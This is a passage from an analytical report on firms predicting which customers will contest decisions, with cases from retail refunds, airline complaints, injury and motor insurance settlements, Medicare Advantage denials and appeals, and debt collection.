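Firms have good reason to doubt some refund claims. Stripe's *Refund abuse* describes customers who return empty boxes or clothes they have worn, or falsely report that a delivery never came. Riskified's *What predicts refund abuse?* reports that false delivery claims are a particular problem in the last three months of the year, when the large number of orders makes them harder to spot, and that refund claims surge in January. False chargebacks cause a similar loss, since the customer keeps the goods and the bank takes back the payment.

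Treating all customers alike is not necessarily kinder. Dishonest customers can take advantage of a shop that refunds every claim instantly, but inspecting every parcel first makes honest customers wait. Riskified cites a National Retail Federation survey in which 68 percent of shoppers said they were unlikely to return to a retailer after waiting more than five days for a refund. A reasonably accurate fraud score could speed up refunds for most honest customers, including those who would never have complained about the wait.

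This argument depends on how often the score is wrong, and the vendors' pages give little evidence on that. A retailer could measure this by inspecting a random sample of returns at every risk level and counting how many of the flagged ones were genuine. Counting chargebacks would be less informative, because honest shoppers who are wrongly denied a refund also have a reason to file them.

The risk of fraud can justify checking a doubtful claim more carefully, but it can't justify giving cash to a valuable or persistent customer and store credit to another once the shop has established that both claims are genuine.

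Limited staff is another possible reason for answering some customers before others, and the airline data offer some support for it. Twitter (2015) reported that its users sent major American airlines more than 100,000 questions, complaints and comments a month. Gunarathne and colleagues found that airlines replied less often, and more slowly, when more complaints had arrived in the previous hour. Staff also had to pick out the complaints from a much larger number of other messages.

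Still, American received the most complaints, about 51,000, and had the highest reply rate, while Virgin America received about 7,000 and answered 38 percent. How many people an airline assigns to answer tweets is partly a business decision. Twitter, which had an interest in saying so, reported that customers who got replies were willing to pay more for a later ticket, so an airline might have gained by hiring more staff.

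An airline that is short of staff can still answer the most urgent complaints first, rather than those from people with the most followers. It could put stranded passengers ahead of people complaining about slow wifi, and the airlines in the study did this to some extent. One group of complaints, mostly about hardship from long delays, had about 14 percent higher odds of a reply than the study's comparison group. Complaints in extreme language had about 45 percent lower odds.

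## Settlement offers on property, motor and injury claims

A policyholder who dislikes a renewal price can switch insurers, but once a house has flooded, no other insurer will sell cover for that loss, as Feinman points out in *The Regulation of Insurance Claim Practices* (2015). The policyholder has also paid the premiums by then, so can't withhold them. Anyone unhappy with the settlement offer has to contest it or accept it.

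People injured by someone else's driving often have even less leverage. They are *third-party claimants*, who claim on the policy of the driver who hit them. They didn't choose the insurer, and the insurer usually has no future premiums to lose by treating them badly.

### From first notice to release

Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits Carol's car. The next day she phones the driver's insurer, which records her age, address and account of the accident. Insurers call this report the first notice of loss. The insurer then decides whether to pay the claim quickly, investigate it for fraud or pass it to a specialist, a step called *triage*. It assigns an adjuster, who may be new or experienced. The adjuster works out what the claim is worth, often using software, and decides how much to offer and when. If Carol accepts, the insurer asks her to sign a *release*, in which she gives up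 any further claims over the accident.

If the insurer predicts that Carol will hire a lawyer, it could change every one of these decisions. It could phone her the same day, give her file to its best negotiator, raise its first offer, or make the offer before she speaks to anyone else. If she signs the release in the second week, she can't ask for more money later, even if her neck still hurts in the sixth month.

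Carol would struggle to tell whether the insurer had handled her claim properly, and even policyholders have few standards to judge this by. Feinman notes that a standard American homeowners policy gives the homeowner eight duties after a loss. It requires little of the insurer beyond paying within 60 days of an agreement or ruling and taking part in appraisals. State laws also require insurers to act promptly and reasonably, but those terms are open to interpretation.

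### Scores that predict lawyers and lawsuits

A *litigation score* is a contest score for claims. It estimates how likely a claimant is to hire a lawyer or sue, or sometimes how much the lawsuit would cost.

*Claims Litigation*, an article by Deloitte consultants in Insurance Thought Leadership, describes a model that predicts litigation costs, built from more than 10,000 injury claims. Its roughly 30 inputs included the claimant's age and gender, the delay before reporting the accident, the distance between the accident and the claimant's home, and the population density of the home zip code. The model used only what the insurer knew on the first day. It identified a tenth of claims whose litigation costs were almost double the average, and another tenth whose costs were less than half the average. The consultants suggest using such scores to choose outside lawyers and decide whether to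 settle or fight.

On its sales page, Ventiv recommends assigning likely litigants to senior adjusters "who can hopefully settle the claims sooner and for lower amounts", and says that claims involving a lawyer can cost up to four times as much as others.

That comparison probably exaggerates what lawyers add, because badly injured people are both owed more and more likely to hire one. According to the Deloitte consultants, the tenth of injury claims with the highest predicted cost can be six times as likely to end in litigation. A fair test would compare claimants with similar injuries, some of whom hired a lawyer for reasons unrelated to how much the insurer owed them. Savych and Neumark used payment delays to get closer to this in their study of workers' compensation. The comparison should also subtract the lawyer's fee, since claimants care about what they keep.

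Suppose Carol's claim is worth $30,000. If she hires a lawyer, the insurer will pay her $30,000 and spend another $8,000 on its defence, while she will keep $20,000 after paying her lawyer a third. Any immediate offer between $20,000 and $38,000 leaves both sides better off than a lawsuit would. An insurer that sees a high litigation score could offer her the full $30,000 within a month, or it could offer $9,000 in the first week, hoping she signs before she learns what the claim is worth.

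Both offers would settle the claim "sooner and for lower amounts", because even $30,000 is less than the $38,000 that a lawsuit would cost the insurer. In the $9,000 case, the insurer is trying to settle before the claimant hires a lawyer, not treating her better because she is likely to sue. To find out whether an insurer uses its litigation score fairly, someone would have to compare its offers with what the claims were worth and check whether claimants with low scores got equally good offers.

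Insurers can also try to predict how claimants with lawyers will respond to an offer, by studying the lawyers. Clyde & Co, a British law firm that works for insurers, promotes data that can help claims handlers "know which firms are likely to accept which level of offer". The trade magazine Insurance Times describes an award entry called Case in Point, which analyses how individual lawyers for claimants negotiate and had reportedly saved one insurer £1 million. With tools like these, an insurer could offer two people different amounts for the same whiplash injury because one of them has a lawyer who settles for less. The only evidence for these predictions is what the sellers advertise.

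### The charge of claims optimization

In 2018, the Center for Economic Justice, an American consumer advocacy group, gave state insurance regulators a presentation on claims optimization, which means paying claimants what they are likely to accept. The group did not name an insurer that had been proven to do this, so its charge belongs in the "alleged" grade.

EIOPA's expert group concludes in its 2021 report that AI systems "should not be allowed" to set compensation offers by using behavioural data to estimate a person's willingness to accept, likelihood of leaving or lifetime value to the company. The group doesn't object in general to using AI to calculate compensation, since it can get people paid faster. It also accepts that an injury often has a range of reasonable values, and that insurers owe it to customers who don't claim to control costs. In its view, an insurer can base its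 offer on the accident, the injury and, if the claimant has lost earnings, their income, but should not offer materially different amounts to people with the same characteristics, the same injury and the same policy.

The heading above that passage is weaker. It says insurers should avoid such practices "when they unfairly harm consumers", especially vulnerable ones, and in essential lines of business. An insurer could read the heading as permission to optimize claims on less essential products, though the passage makes no such exception. The report is not binding and does not represent EIOPA's official position.

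One of the group's suggested safeguards would also work badly against this practice. The group proposes judging a claims model partly by how often cases need escalation, for example to a complaints procedure, a regulator or a lawyer. A model that paid likely complainers in full and underpaid everyone else would score well on that measure.

The expert group's report doesn't document any insurer estimating claimants' willingness to accept an offer. It is good evidence only that people who know the industry thought the practice plausible enough to warn against.

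### Colossus and payments to everyone

The evidence is firmer on Colossus, a program that many large American insurers have used to value injuries. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) sets out the case behind the Consumer Federation of America's charge that insurers used such software to underpay across the board. Romano had been Allstate's chief in-house expert on Colossus.

Colossus contains about 600 injury codes, each with a severity value, and the insurer decides how many dollars a point of severity is worth in each region. An adjuster enters the injuries, the treatment and the prognosis, and the program recommends a settlement range. The bottom of the range is usually 20 percent below the top. The insurer sets the dollar values through a process called tuning. It has experienced adjusters value hypothetical claims, then compares the program's recommendations with past settlements.

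If a claimant's injuries add up to 50 points at $200 each, Colossus recommends a settlement between $8,000 and $10,000. If the insurer cuts the value of a point to $160, the range for the same injuries drops to between $6,400 and $8,000.

Romano and Hunter also describe less visible methods. An adjuster can record an injury as resolved when the patient still needs treatment. Some insurers also left jury verdicts out of the data they used for tuning. Verdicts are outside evidence of what an injury is worth, so when an insurer excludes them, one claimant's win in court doesn't raise later offers to people who don't contest.

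The class action *Hensley v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, against the vendor of Colossus and others, made much of the sales material public. One company presentation listed what Colossus "really" does, starting with "Lowers indemnity payouts", and gave the average saving as 19.8 percent. Romano and Hunter report that class members received more than $400 million in settlement. Separately, Allstate reached a $10 million settlement with state regulators in 2010. In an agreement with 47 states, it promised to tell claimants when it used Colossus and to change how it tuned the program. Romano and Hunter argue that the changes had little substance, and complain that the examiners never interviewed Romano.

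Vendors publicly say the program is meant to help different adjusters value the same injury alike. Romano and Hunter accept this as a legitimate aim, and such consistency could protect quiet claimants if the insurer tuned the program honestly. Lower payouts don't prove underpayment, since adjusters may have overpaid some claims before. But the court records establish that vendors sold the program as a way to pay less, and that insurers could tune it to do so. As Romano and Hunter describe it, the program bases its valuation on the injury, not on how likely the claimant is to object, so their account doesn't show insurers singling out people who wouldn't object.

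### Allstate and claimants without lawyers

Allstate's redesign of its claims process in the 1990s had more to do with contesting. According to Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group that described the internal documents, the consultancy McKinsey advised Allstate to sort claims into three groups: those where the claimant had no lawyer, those where the claimant had a lawyer and Allstate would settle, and those where the claimant had a lawyer and Allstate would go to trial. According to a handwritten comment from the testing phase, "the results have been amazing" when staff reached claimants before they had lawyers.

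Allstate resisted handing over these records, saying they contained trade secrets. A Missouri judge fined it $25,000 a day for refusing, and after the state's Supreme Court ordered disclosure, it produced more than 120,000 pages, as Insurance Journal reported in *Allstate Settles In Missouri Disputed Records Case* (2008). One slide was titled "Good Hands or Boxing Gloves", a play on the company's slogan, "You're in good hands with Allstate."

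A Washington State case shows how the gentler approach worked. In November 1997, a driver insured by Allstate ran a stop sign and hit Janet Jones's van, badly injuring her face and head. Three days later an Allstate adjuster wrote to Jones, promising "quality service" and calling herself Jones's claim representative. Over the next two months the adjuster spoke to Jones's husband almost daily and helped him get his own insurer to pay. When he mentioned having met lawyers about a possibly faulty seat belt, she said she couldn't represent him if he hired a lawyer. In January, when the hospital bills already came to nearly $75,000, she sent a cheque for $25,000 with a release and a note asking for a signature.

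The $25,000 offer was the most that the driver's policy would pay for the injury, but the release covered every person or company that might be responsible, so it threatened the couple's claim against the van's manufacturer. Justice Bridge (2002), in *Jones v. Allstate Ins*, held for the majority of the state's Supreme Court that the adjuster had been practising law and had fallen below a lawyer's standard of care. Bridge also relied on internal documents indicating that Allstate aimed to reduce the involvement of lawyers and so pay less on claims.

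Allstate denied that its adjuster had advised the couple to sign, saying she had filled in a standard form and asked them to return it if they accepted. The insurers' trade association defended the friendly approach as good service and warned that the ruling could force insurers to treat claimants as adversaries, according to Insurance Journal's *Non-adversarial Adjusters Advising Claimants Are Practicing Law, Court Rules* (2002). The association had a point, since Jones's husband said the adjuster had been more helpful than his own insurer. But outsiders can find it hard to tell such help from an effort to discourage claimants from hiring a lawyer.

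Allstate also gave claimants without lawyers a leaflet called "Do I Need an Attorney?" Maryland's regulator got the company to revise it (Insurance Journal, *Maryland Reaches Agreement with Allstate to Revise ‘Do I Need An Attorney’*, 2000). A Pennsylvania court held that Allstate had used the leaflet to confuse claimants and illegally discourage them from hiring lawyers, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Allstate discouraged claims*.

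An Allstate customer in Hawaii fell asleep at the wheel and hit the car of Priscilla Young, who was 84. Allstate never offered her more than $5,300, and a jury awarded her nearly $200,000. She then sued Allstate, alleging that it used computers to undervalue claims and fought almost every claimant who refused its offer or hired a lawyer, so that lawyers couldn't afford to take such cases. Beh, Eyerly and colleagues explain in *Key Issues in Hawai'i Insurance Law Answered by the Moon Court* that the Hawaii Supreme Court refused to create a new right to sue over "malicious defense", partly to protect defendants' freedom to defend themselves vigorously, but let her claim for emotional distress go ahead.

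If Young's allegations were true, Allstate gave worse treatment to people who contested, instead of paying them more to settle. It also sorted claimants by whether they already had a lawyer, which takes no prediction. Allstate was trying to lower people's chance of contesting, whereas a firm that relies on a contest score takes that chance as given. The records still show that a major insurer thought influencing who hired a lawyer was worth a lot of money, and it could have used a litigation score to decide which claimants to focus on first.

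Allstate said its critics relied on snippets taken out of context. It also said that state regulators regularly review its claims practices, that it fights fraud to keep insurance affordable, and that its customers renew at very high rates, according to Claims Journal's *Consumer Advocates Criticize Allstate’s Claims Practices* (2008). The renewal rates don't rebut the criticism, because neither Jones nor Young was claiming on her own policy. Allstate also cited a Kentucky case in which a claimant sued it over unfair settlement practices and lost, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Allstate Releases Massive McKinsey Report* (2008).

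### Low first offers on written-off cars

British regulators have come closest to documenting settlement offers that depend on who will object. The FCA surveyed 12 firms with about 70 percent of the motor insurance market on how they paid for stolen and written-off cars. Its *Findings of multi-firm review into insurers' valuation of vehicles* (2024) reports that firms sometimes opened with an offer below their own estimate of the car's value, or at the bottom of a range. They expected to pay more if the customer challenged the offer or complained, even if the customer gave no new information. The FCA concluded that customers could get systematically different results, "largely based on their propensity to challenge and/or complain".

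Suppose three trade guides value a car model at £9,000, £9,400 and £10,000, and an insurer offers each of three owners £9,000. One says on the phone that this isn't enough and gets £9,400. Another takes the dispute to the Financial Ombudsman and gets £10,000, because the ombudsman relies on the highest guide if it finds the offer unfair and has no evidence for a lower figure. The third accepts £9,000, perhaps because she needs another car quickly.

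This evidence counts as documented in use, but it documents only that firms made low opening offers and raised them for people who objected. The FCA did not report that any firm predicted who would object, and it found no staff targets or incentives that would encourage low valuations. An insurer with an accurate contest score could offer the second owner £10,000 at the start, and there would then be no increase to record.

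Most of the firms had no basic data on how often they raised first offers, by how much or why, and some relied on complaints to find out whether anything was wrong. But Sobers, in *Are car insurers underpaying claims?*, an article for the consumer group Which?, cites FCA figures showing that only 5 percent of car insurance claimants complain, although insurers uphold 62 percent of insurance complaints in general.

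Sobers also describes a couple whose Kia was written off after another driver hit it. Their insurer, Hastings Direct, offered £8,400, then £8,610, then £9,285, and they accepted £9,300. Hastings said it based its first offer on the information it had then, and raised it after receiving more, including an engineer's report and photographs. That could reasonably explain most of the £900 increase, but in Sobers's account, the first £210 came after the couple refused the offer and before the company's expert valued the car.

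In September 2025, the FCA announced that its work would lead to £200 million in repayments to about 270,000 motorists whose claims were underpaid, or roughly £740 each. Direct Line had to review five years of claims, and Admiral set aside £50 million. Insurers are contacting the affected motorists directly, so people who never complained will also be paid. The FCA attributed the underpayments mainly to some insurers automatically deducting money for damage they assumed a car already had. It didn't say how much of the £200 million, if any, would go to people who had simply accepted a low first offer.

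## Health coverage denials and the prediction of appeals

British car insurers mostly kept no record of how often they raised a first offer. By contrast, patients can file a formal appeal when an American health insurer refuses to cover care, and outsiders can count how many appeal and how many win. A patient who doesn't appeal may go without the care, which is a more serious loss than the several hundred pounds a car owner may lose by not objecting.

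### Prior authorization and appeals

More than half of the people in Medicare now get their coverage from a private insurer through Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member. The insurer must cover at least what traditional Medicare would, and it keeps whatever it doesn't spend.

Insurers limit spending partly through *prior authorization*, which requires the insurer to approve certain care before the patient gets it. They made nearly 53 million of these decisions for Medicare Advantage members in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. Traditional Medicare rarely uses prior authorization, but 95 percent of Medicare Advantage members are in plans that require it for a stay in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and therapy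 after an illness or operation.

Suppose Ruth, who is 84, breaks her hip. After surgery, her doctor asks her insurer to approve three weeks in a skilled nursing facility. The insurer refuses because it thinks she could recover at home with visits from a nurse. Ruth can go home, pay for the facility herself or appeal, and her doctor can also appeal for her. If either of them appeals, the insurer reconsiders its decision. If it still refuses, the case goes to an independent reviewer.

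Even patients who win an appeal can lose time and money. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, and many members must pay part of the cost of each extra day in hospital.

### What UnitedHealthcare's staff discussed

The best evidence that a health insurer considered predicting appeals is in *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations under Senator Richard Blumenthal. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, and focused on post-acute care, which follows a hospital stay.

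UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. Its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4 percent in 2019 to 12.6 percent in 2022. That was the first full year in which naviHealth, bought by UnitedHealthcare's parent in 2020, managed these requests.

On 7 December 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees met to discuss how naviHealth could use AI and machine learning. A director of clinical value wrote in an email that the group's goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", which would avoid appeals and reversals. The group had discussed how to collect better clinical information at the start, and how to "identify cases which may result in an appeal (using appeal data)" and act on them sooner.

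The group met again on 9 January 2023. According to an email summarizing the meeting, the company had seen a high level of appeals and reversals in post-acute care. About 15 percent of naviHealth's requests still came through another UnitedHealthcare portal, and a naviHealth employee said that requests made through naviHealth's own checklist were much less likely to need a follow-up. The meeting ended with the question of whether the company could apply machine learning to past appeals, flag new cases that resembled them, and find out what it could do in clinical review "to change the outcome of the appeal".

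The Senate staff acknowledge that collecting information earlier was one way to get decisions right. But they suggest the company may have been aiming at cases likely to be appealed, "rather than wrongful denials generally". If so, patients who don't appeal would still go without care.

The emails are consistent with both readings. Much would depend on what the model predicted. If UnitedHealthcare trained it to predict which denials people appeal, it might mainly identify hospitals that have staff who file appeals. If the company trained it to predict which appeals succeed, it might show that denials are often wrong when, for example, a stroke patient's therapy notes arrive late. UnitedHealthcare could then recheck every such denial, including those that nobody would have appealed. According to the Senate staff's summary, the group was exploring both predictions.

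An insurer can reduce the number of denials reversed on appeal by making fewer mistakes or by defending its denials better. Humana worked on its defence in 2019, when it changed the templates its reviewers used to explain decisions. A lead medical director wrote that some of the changes would help the company "to uphold a denial on appeal". A clearer explanation is not improper in itself, but it doesn't make the original decision any more correct.

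This evidence belongs in the "documented as explored" grade because the emails show that employees discussed predicting appeals, but not that UnitedHealthcare built a model or used one to decide a request. The subcommittee's documents mostly cover 2018 to 2022, so they would be unlikely to reveal a model introduced later.

### How many denials nobody tests

A June 2026 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, shows how few denials patients appeal. It examined how 19 insurers handled requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. These insurers had 29.3 million members, about 86 percent of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed (2026), an association of long-term care professionals.

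The insurers denied 12 percent of the requests. Patients and their providers appealed 18 percent of the denials. The insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials, a share called the *overturn rate*.

Out of every 1,000 requests, then:

- the insurers denied 120;
- patients or providers appealed about 22 of those denials;
- the insurers reversed about 21 of the 22;
- nobody appealed the other 98.

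It would be easy to conclude from the overturn rate that 95 percent of the denials were wrong, but nobody knows what would have happened to the 98. Let *a* be the share of denials that people appealed, *r* the overturn rate, and *u* the share of the unappealed denials that the insurers would have reversed if someone had appealed. If everyone had appealed, the share of all denials reversed would have been:

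a × r + (1 − a) × u

With *a* at 18 percent and *r* at 95 percent, the first part comes to about 17 percent. Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, the insurers would have reversed somewhere between 17 and 99 percent of the denials, or about 21 to 119 of the 120.

The gap between these bounds is 82 percentage points, which equals the share of denials that nobody appealed. A different overturn rate would shift both bounds equally and leave the gap unchanged. To narrow it, more patients would have to appeal, or someone would have to re-decide a sample of the unappealed cases.

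HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two expensive kinds of care. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions, and inpatient rehabilitation facilities provide intensive therapy, for example after a stroke. The last column of the table shows the result of the same formula for each kind of care.

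| Type of care | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appealed denials reversed | Denials that would be reversed if all were appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% to 99% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% to 82% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% to 77% |

Many more denials go unappealed in the other two rows than in the skilled nursing row, although its 95 percent figure is the most striking. The insurers denied 650 of 1,000 requests for a long-term care hospital, and nobody appealed 416 of those denials.

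People also appealed more often when the care was more expensive. According to KFF, Medicare pays an average of $16,000 for a skilled nursing stay, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital. Dukes and Zhu's theory of hassle would predict more appeals for expensive care, but hospitals may also give sicker patients more help with appeals.

### Why appealed denials are not a fair sample

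Doctors can often tell which denials are mistaken, and they have little reason to spend time on an appeal they expect to lose. If they mostly appeal the strong cases, unappealed denials will be correct more often than appealed ones.

An earlier inspector general review avoided this problem by sampling denials at random. It covered prior authorization decisions that 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers made in 2019, and found that 13 percent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules, as the American Hospital Association (2022) reported. The review was not limited to skilled nursing, so its result may not apply to the 98 untested denials. If 13 percent of those were also wrong, the insurers would have reversed about 28 percent of all skilled nursing denials on appeal, much closer to the lower bound than to 95 percent.

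Many people with strong cases may also not appeal. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher quoted in *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency* (Connole, 2026), says that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Their relatives may have to take over during a family crisis, often with no experience of this kind of care. Across all Medicare Advantage services, people appeal only 11.5 percent of prior authorization denials, according to a KFF figure that Yaver cites. The insurers in the 2026 review denied 40 percent of skilled nursing requests from people already living in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent of requests from everyone else. Many nursing home residents would probably struggle to appeal without help.

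A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was wrong given the information the insurer had. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, told Connole that insurers often reverse a denial because the provider's office has sent documents missing from the original request. It complained that HHS OIG had not separated administrative denials from medical ones. This is a reasonable objection to treating the overturn rate as an error rate. But if missing paperwork explains most reversals, it probably also explains many unappealed denials, and those patients may have gone without care they qualified for.

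KFF suggests another explanation, which is that an insurer that expects few appeals may prefer to grant an appeal rather than risk losing before the independent reviewer, which would hurt its star rating. It could then reverse even some denials it thought were right. This incentive should weaken once CMS drops the appeals measures from the ratings.

If insurers used contest scores, the appealed cases would be even less representative. Suppose the insurers had known which 22 of the 120 patients would appeal and had approved those requests at the start. The inspector general would have found a denial rate of 9.8 percent (98 of 1,000 requests), with no appeals and therefore no reversals, but the 98 patients would have been no better off.

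An insurer would save little money directly by doing this. Suppose a skilled nursing stay for Ruth would cost her insurer $16,000, home care $4,000, and handling an appeal $500. Under the decision rule for settlement offers, denying her request is cheaper unless she has more than a 96 percent chance of appealing and winning. If the insurer cared only about these costs, it would deny nearly everyone, including most of the people likely to appeal. As with complaints, a contest score would be worth more if regulators acted on the number of appeals.

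### Betting that few people will appeal

An insurer can profit from patients' reluctance to appeal if it knows roughly how many will appeal, even without predicting which ones. The evidence about Cigna concerns this kind of overall estimate.

In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system that let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months, they used it to deny more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The claims were for care that patients had already received, so PxDx is not a form of prior authorization.

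One of the reporters later told PBS about an internal presentation on whether to add a test of the autonomic nervous system to the programme. Cigna's cost-benefit analysis assumed that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. If Cigna had denied 1,000 tests at $200 each, and 5 percent of patients had appealed and won, it would have paid for 50 tests and saved $190,000, less the cost of handling appeals. It could have done this without predicting which patients would appeal.

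With an accurate contest score, Cigna could have paid those 50 claims immediately. It would have saved the same $190,000 and avoided the appeals and perhaps some of the publicity. Van Terheyden, a patient in ProPublica's article, was suspicious of his denial, which turned out to be one of about 60,000 that a single Cigna doctor signed in a month.

The lawsuit over nH Predict, naviHealth's algorithm, also alleges that the defendants counted on low appeal rates. NaviHealth uses the algorithm to estimate how long a patient will need care, not whether the patient will appeal. The algorithm compares each new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026). The Senate report describes a naviHealth document projecting that a patient admitted to a nursing facility in June 2019 would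 need 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth ended coverage on the 17th day.

The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth knew that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed and that they won about 90 percent of their appeals. Potter, a former Cigna executive who now criticizes the industry, traces the widely repeated claim that the algorithm has a "90 percent error rate" to this allegation. But if people appealed only 0.2 percent of denials, the algorithm's error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 percent to 99.98 percent.

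The lawsuit's appeal rate is also far below the 18 percent that HHS OIG found, but the lawsuit concerns UnitedHealth's decisions to stop paying for a stay, while HHS OIG looked at requests for admission. An insurer relying on low appeal rates would need a separate estimate for each type of decision.

### The lawsuits and the senators' letter

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, is among those suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict, and his is the lead case in the lawsuit. Lokken broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter writes that UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of rehabilitation, after which the family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies most of the allegations but says that there were appeals on Lokken's behalf.

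The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. Those two claims depend on UnitedHealthcare's coverage documents, which state that clinical staff and physicians would make its decisions. The company says nH Predict doesn't make coverage decisions. The court therefore has to decide whether an algorithm took the place of doctors, and the plaintiffs could win without showing that the company relied on people not appealing.

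The case may still bring out relevant records. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what benefits the company expected from it and what savings it projected when it bought naviHealth. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm's source code or data.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of a class, and said the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). Those dates may slip, because on 1 September the court extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked both sides to propose changes to the rest of the timetable (*Minute Entry*, 2026). Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class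 action.

The lawsuit over PxDx is at a similar stage. Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory". In March 2025 the court dismissed some claims and removed three plaintiffs from others. Judge Drozd's *Minute Order* (2026) set a deadline of 15 October 2026 for the request to sue as a class. In August, Cigna and the two remaining plaintiffs, Dababneh and Rentsch, asked for more time in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026).

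On 14 July 2026, Senators Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to UnitedHealthcare in the most direct attempt to find out what it did after its January 2023 meeting (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2026). They note that the company reversed 99.7 percent of the skilled nursing denials that people appealed. Its denial rate for skilled nursing admissions rose from 12.6 percent in 2022 to 12.9 percent in June 2024. AHIP argues that HHS OIG's figures predate insurers' June 2025 commitments to simplify prior authorization, so the figures can't show whether the company has improved since then.

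The senators asked for records from January 2023 onwards and set a deadline of 28 July 2026. They wanted the yearly numbers of denials, appeals and reversals for each type of facility, all records about how UnitedHealthcare handles appeals of post-acute denials, and a list of the predictive technologies it uses to evaluate care or payment. They didn't ask specifically whether the company predicts who will appeal, but a full answer would have to include any model that resulted from the 2022 discussions.

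They also asked whether company policy still barred AI from making a final denial. UnitedHealthcare had told the subcommittee during its earlier investigation that people made those decisions, according to a letter from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2025). An insurer could follow that policy and still use a contest score, because a doctor would make every denial and the score would only determine which ones were reviewed again before the patient heard about them.

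## Debt collection

Debt collectors have at least as much reason to want to know who will object as insurers, who keep their money when a patient doesn't appeal a denial. If someone doesn't answer a collector's lawsuit, a court will often order them to pay without looking closely at whether they owe the debt.

### From buying a debt to suing over it

When banks and retailers give up on collecting a debt, they often sell it to a *debt buyer* for much less than the amount owed. Encore Capital Group, the largest American debt buyer, spent about $1.4 billion on debts in 2025 and collected about $2.6 billion, including money from debts it had bought earlier, according to its *2025 Annual Report*.

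Suppose a bank is selling Dan's unpaid $2,000 credit card debt along with thousands of others. Encore, a debt buyer, uses models to estimate how likely each person is to pay and how much, then adds up the estimates to decide what to bid. Once it owns the debts, it sets aside people it thinks can't pay. It contacts the rest by letter, phone, email or text, offers payment plans and sometimes discounts, and matches its approach to each person's "predicted payment behavior". If Dan doesn't respond and seems "able, but unwilling" to pay, Encore generally refers his account to lawyers, who decide whether to sue.

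These scores predict whether people will pay, not whether they will dispute the debt. A buyer that could also predict disputes could use that prediction at every step. If Dan seemed likely to demand proof, the buyer might bid less for his debt or get his old statements from the bank before contacting him. It could give his account to an experienced collector, or send him a carefully worded letter instead of phoning. It might offer him 50 percent off when someone else with the same debt would get 20 percent off, or decide not to sue him at all. Encore's description shows that payment scoring is in use, but these uses of dispute prediction are hypothetical.

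A payment score might also pick up some disputes by accident. A person who refuses to pay because the debt belongs to someone else with the same name can look as "unwilling" as one who ignores bills.

### Disputing a debt

The main American law on debt collection is the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA), which covers debt buyers and agencies that collect for others, but generally not banks collecting their own loans. Collectors must tell consumers in writing how much they owe and when their time to dispute the debt runs out, according to The Journalist's Resource. If a consumer disputes the debt in writing within 30 days of getting this notice, the collector must stop collecting until it has sent them verification. If the collector reports a disputed debt to a credit bureau, it must add that the consumer disputes it. If the consumer does nothing, the collector may assume the debt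 is valid, but a court cannot treat the consumer's silence as an admission.

A collector doesn't have to verify a debt until somebody disputes it. A collector with poor records could therefore avoid most verification by pursuing people who won't dispute their debts.

Complaints suggest that collectors often pursue the wrong person or the wrong amount. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, received about 207,800 debt collection complaints in 2024, up from about 109,900 in 2023 (CFPB, 2025, as reported in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Releases Annual Report on Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA)*, 2025). The most common complaints were about debts that people said they didn't owe, often because of mistaken identity or identity theft (CU Times' *CFPB Report Flags Widespread Debt Collection Violations as Bureau's Future Uncertain*, 2025). People most often answered "I do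 not know" when asked what type of debt was involved, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2025).

Orrick also reports that, of the complaints they answered, companies closed 67 percent with an explanation, 27 percent with non-monetary relief and 0.2 percent with money, which works out at roughly 300 payments. Complaining could still help without a payment, since someone who hasn't paid a mistaken debt needs the collector to stop, not a refund.

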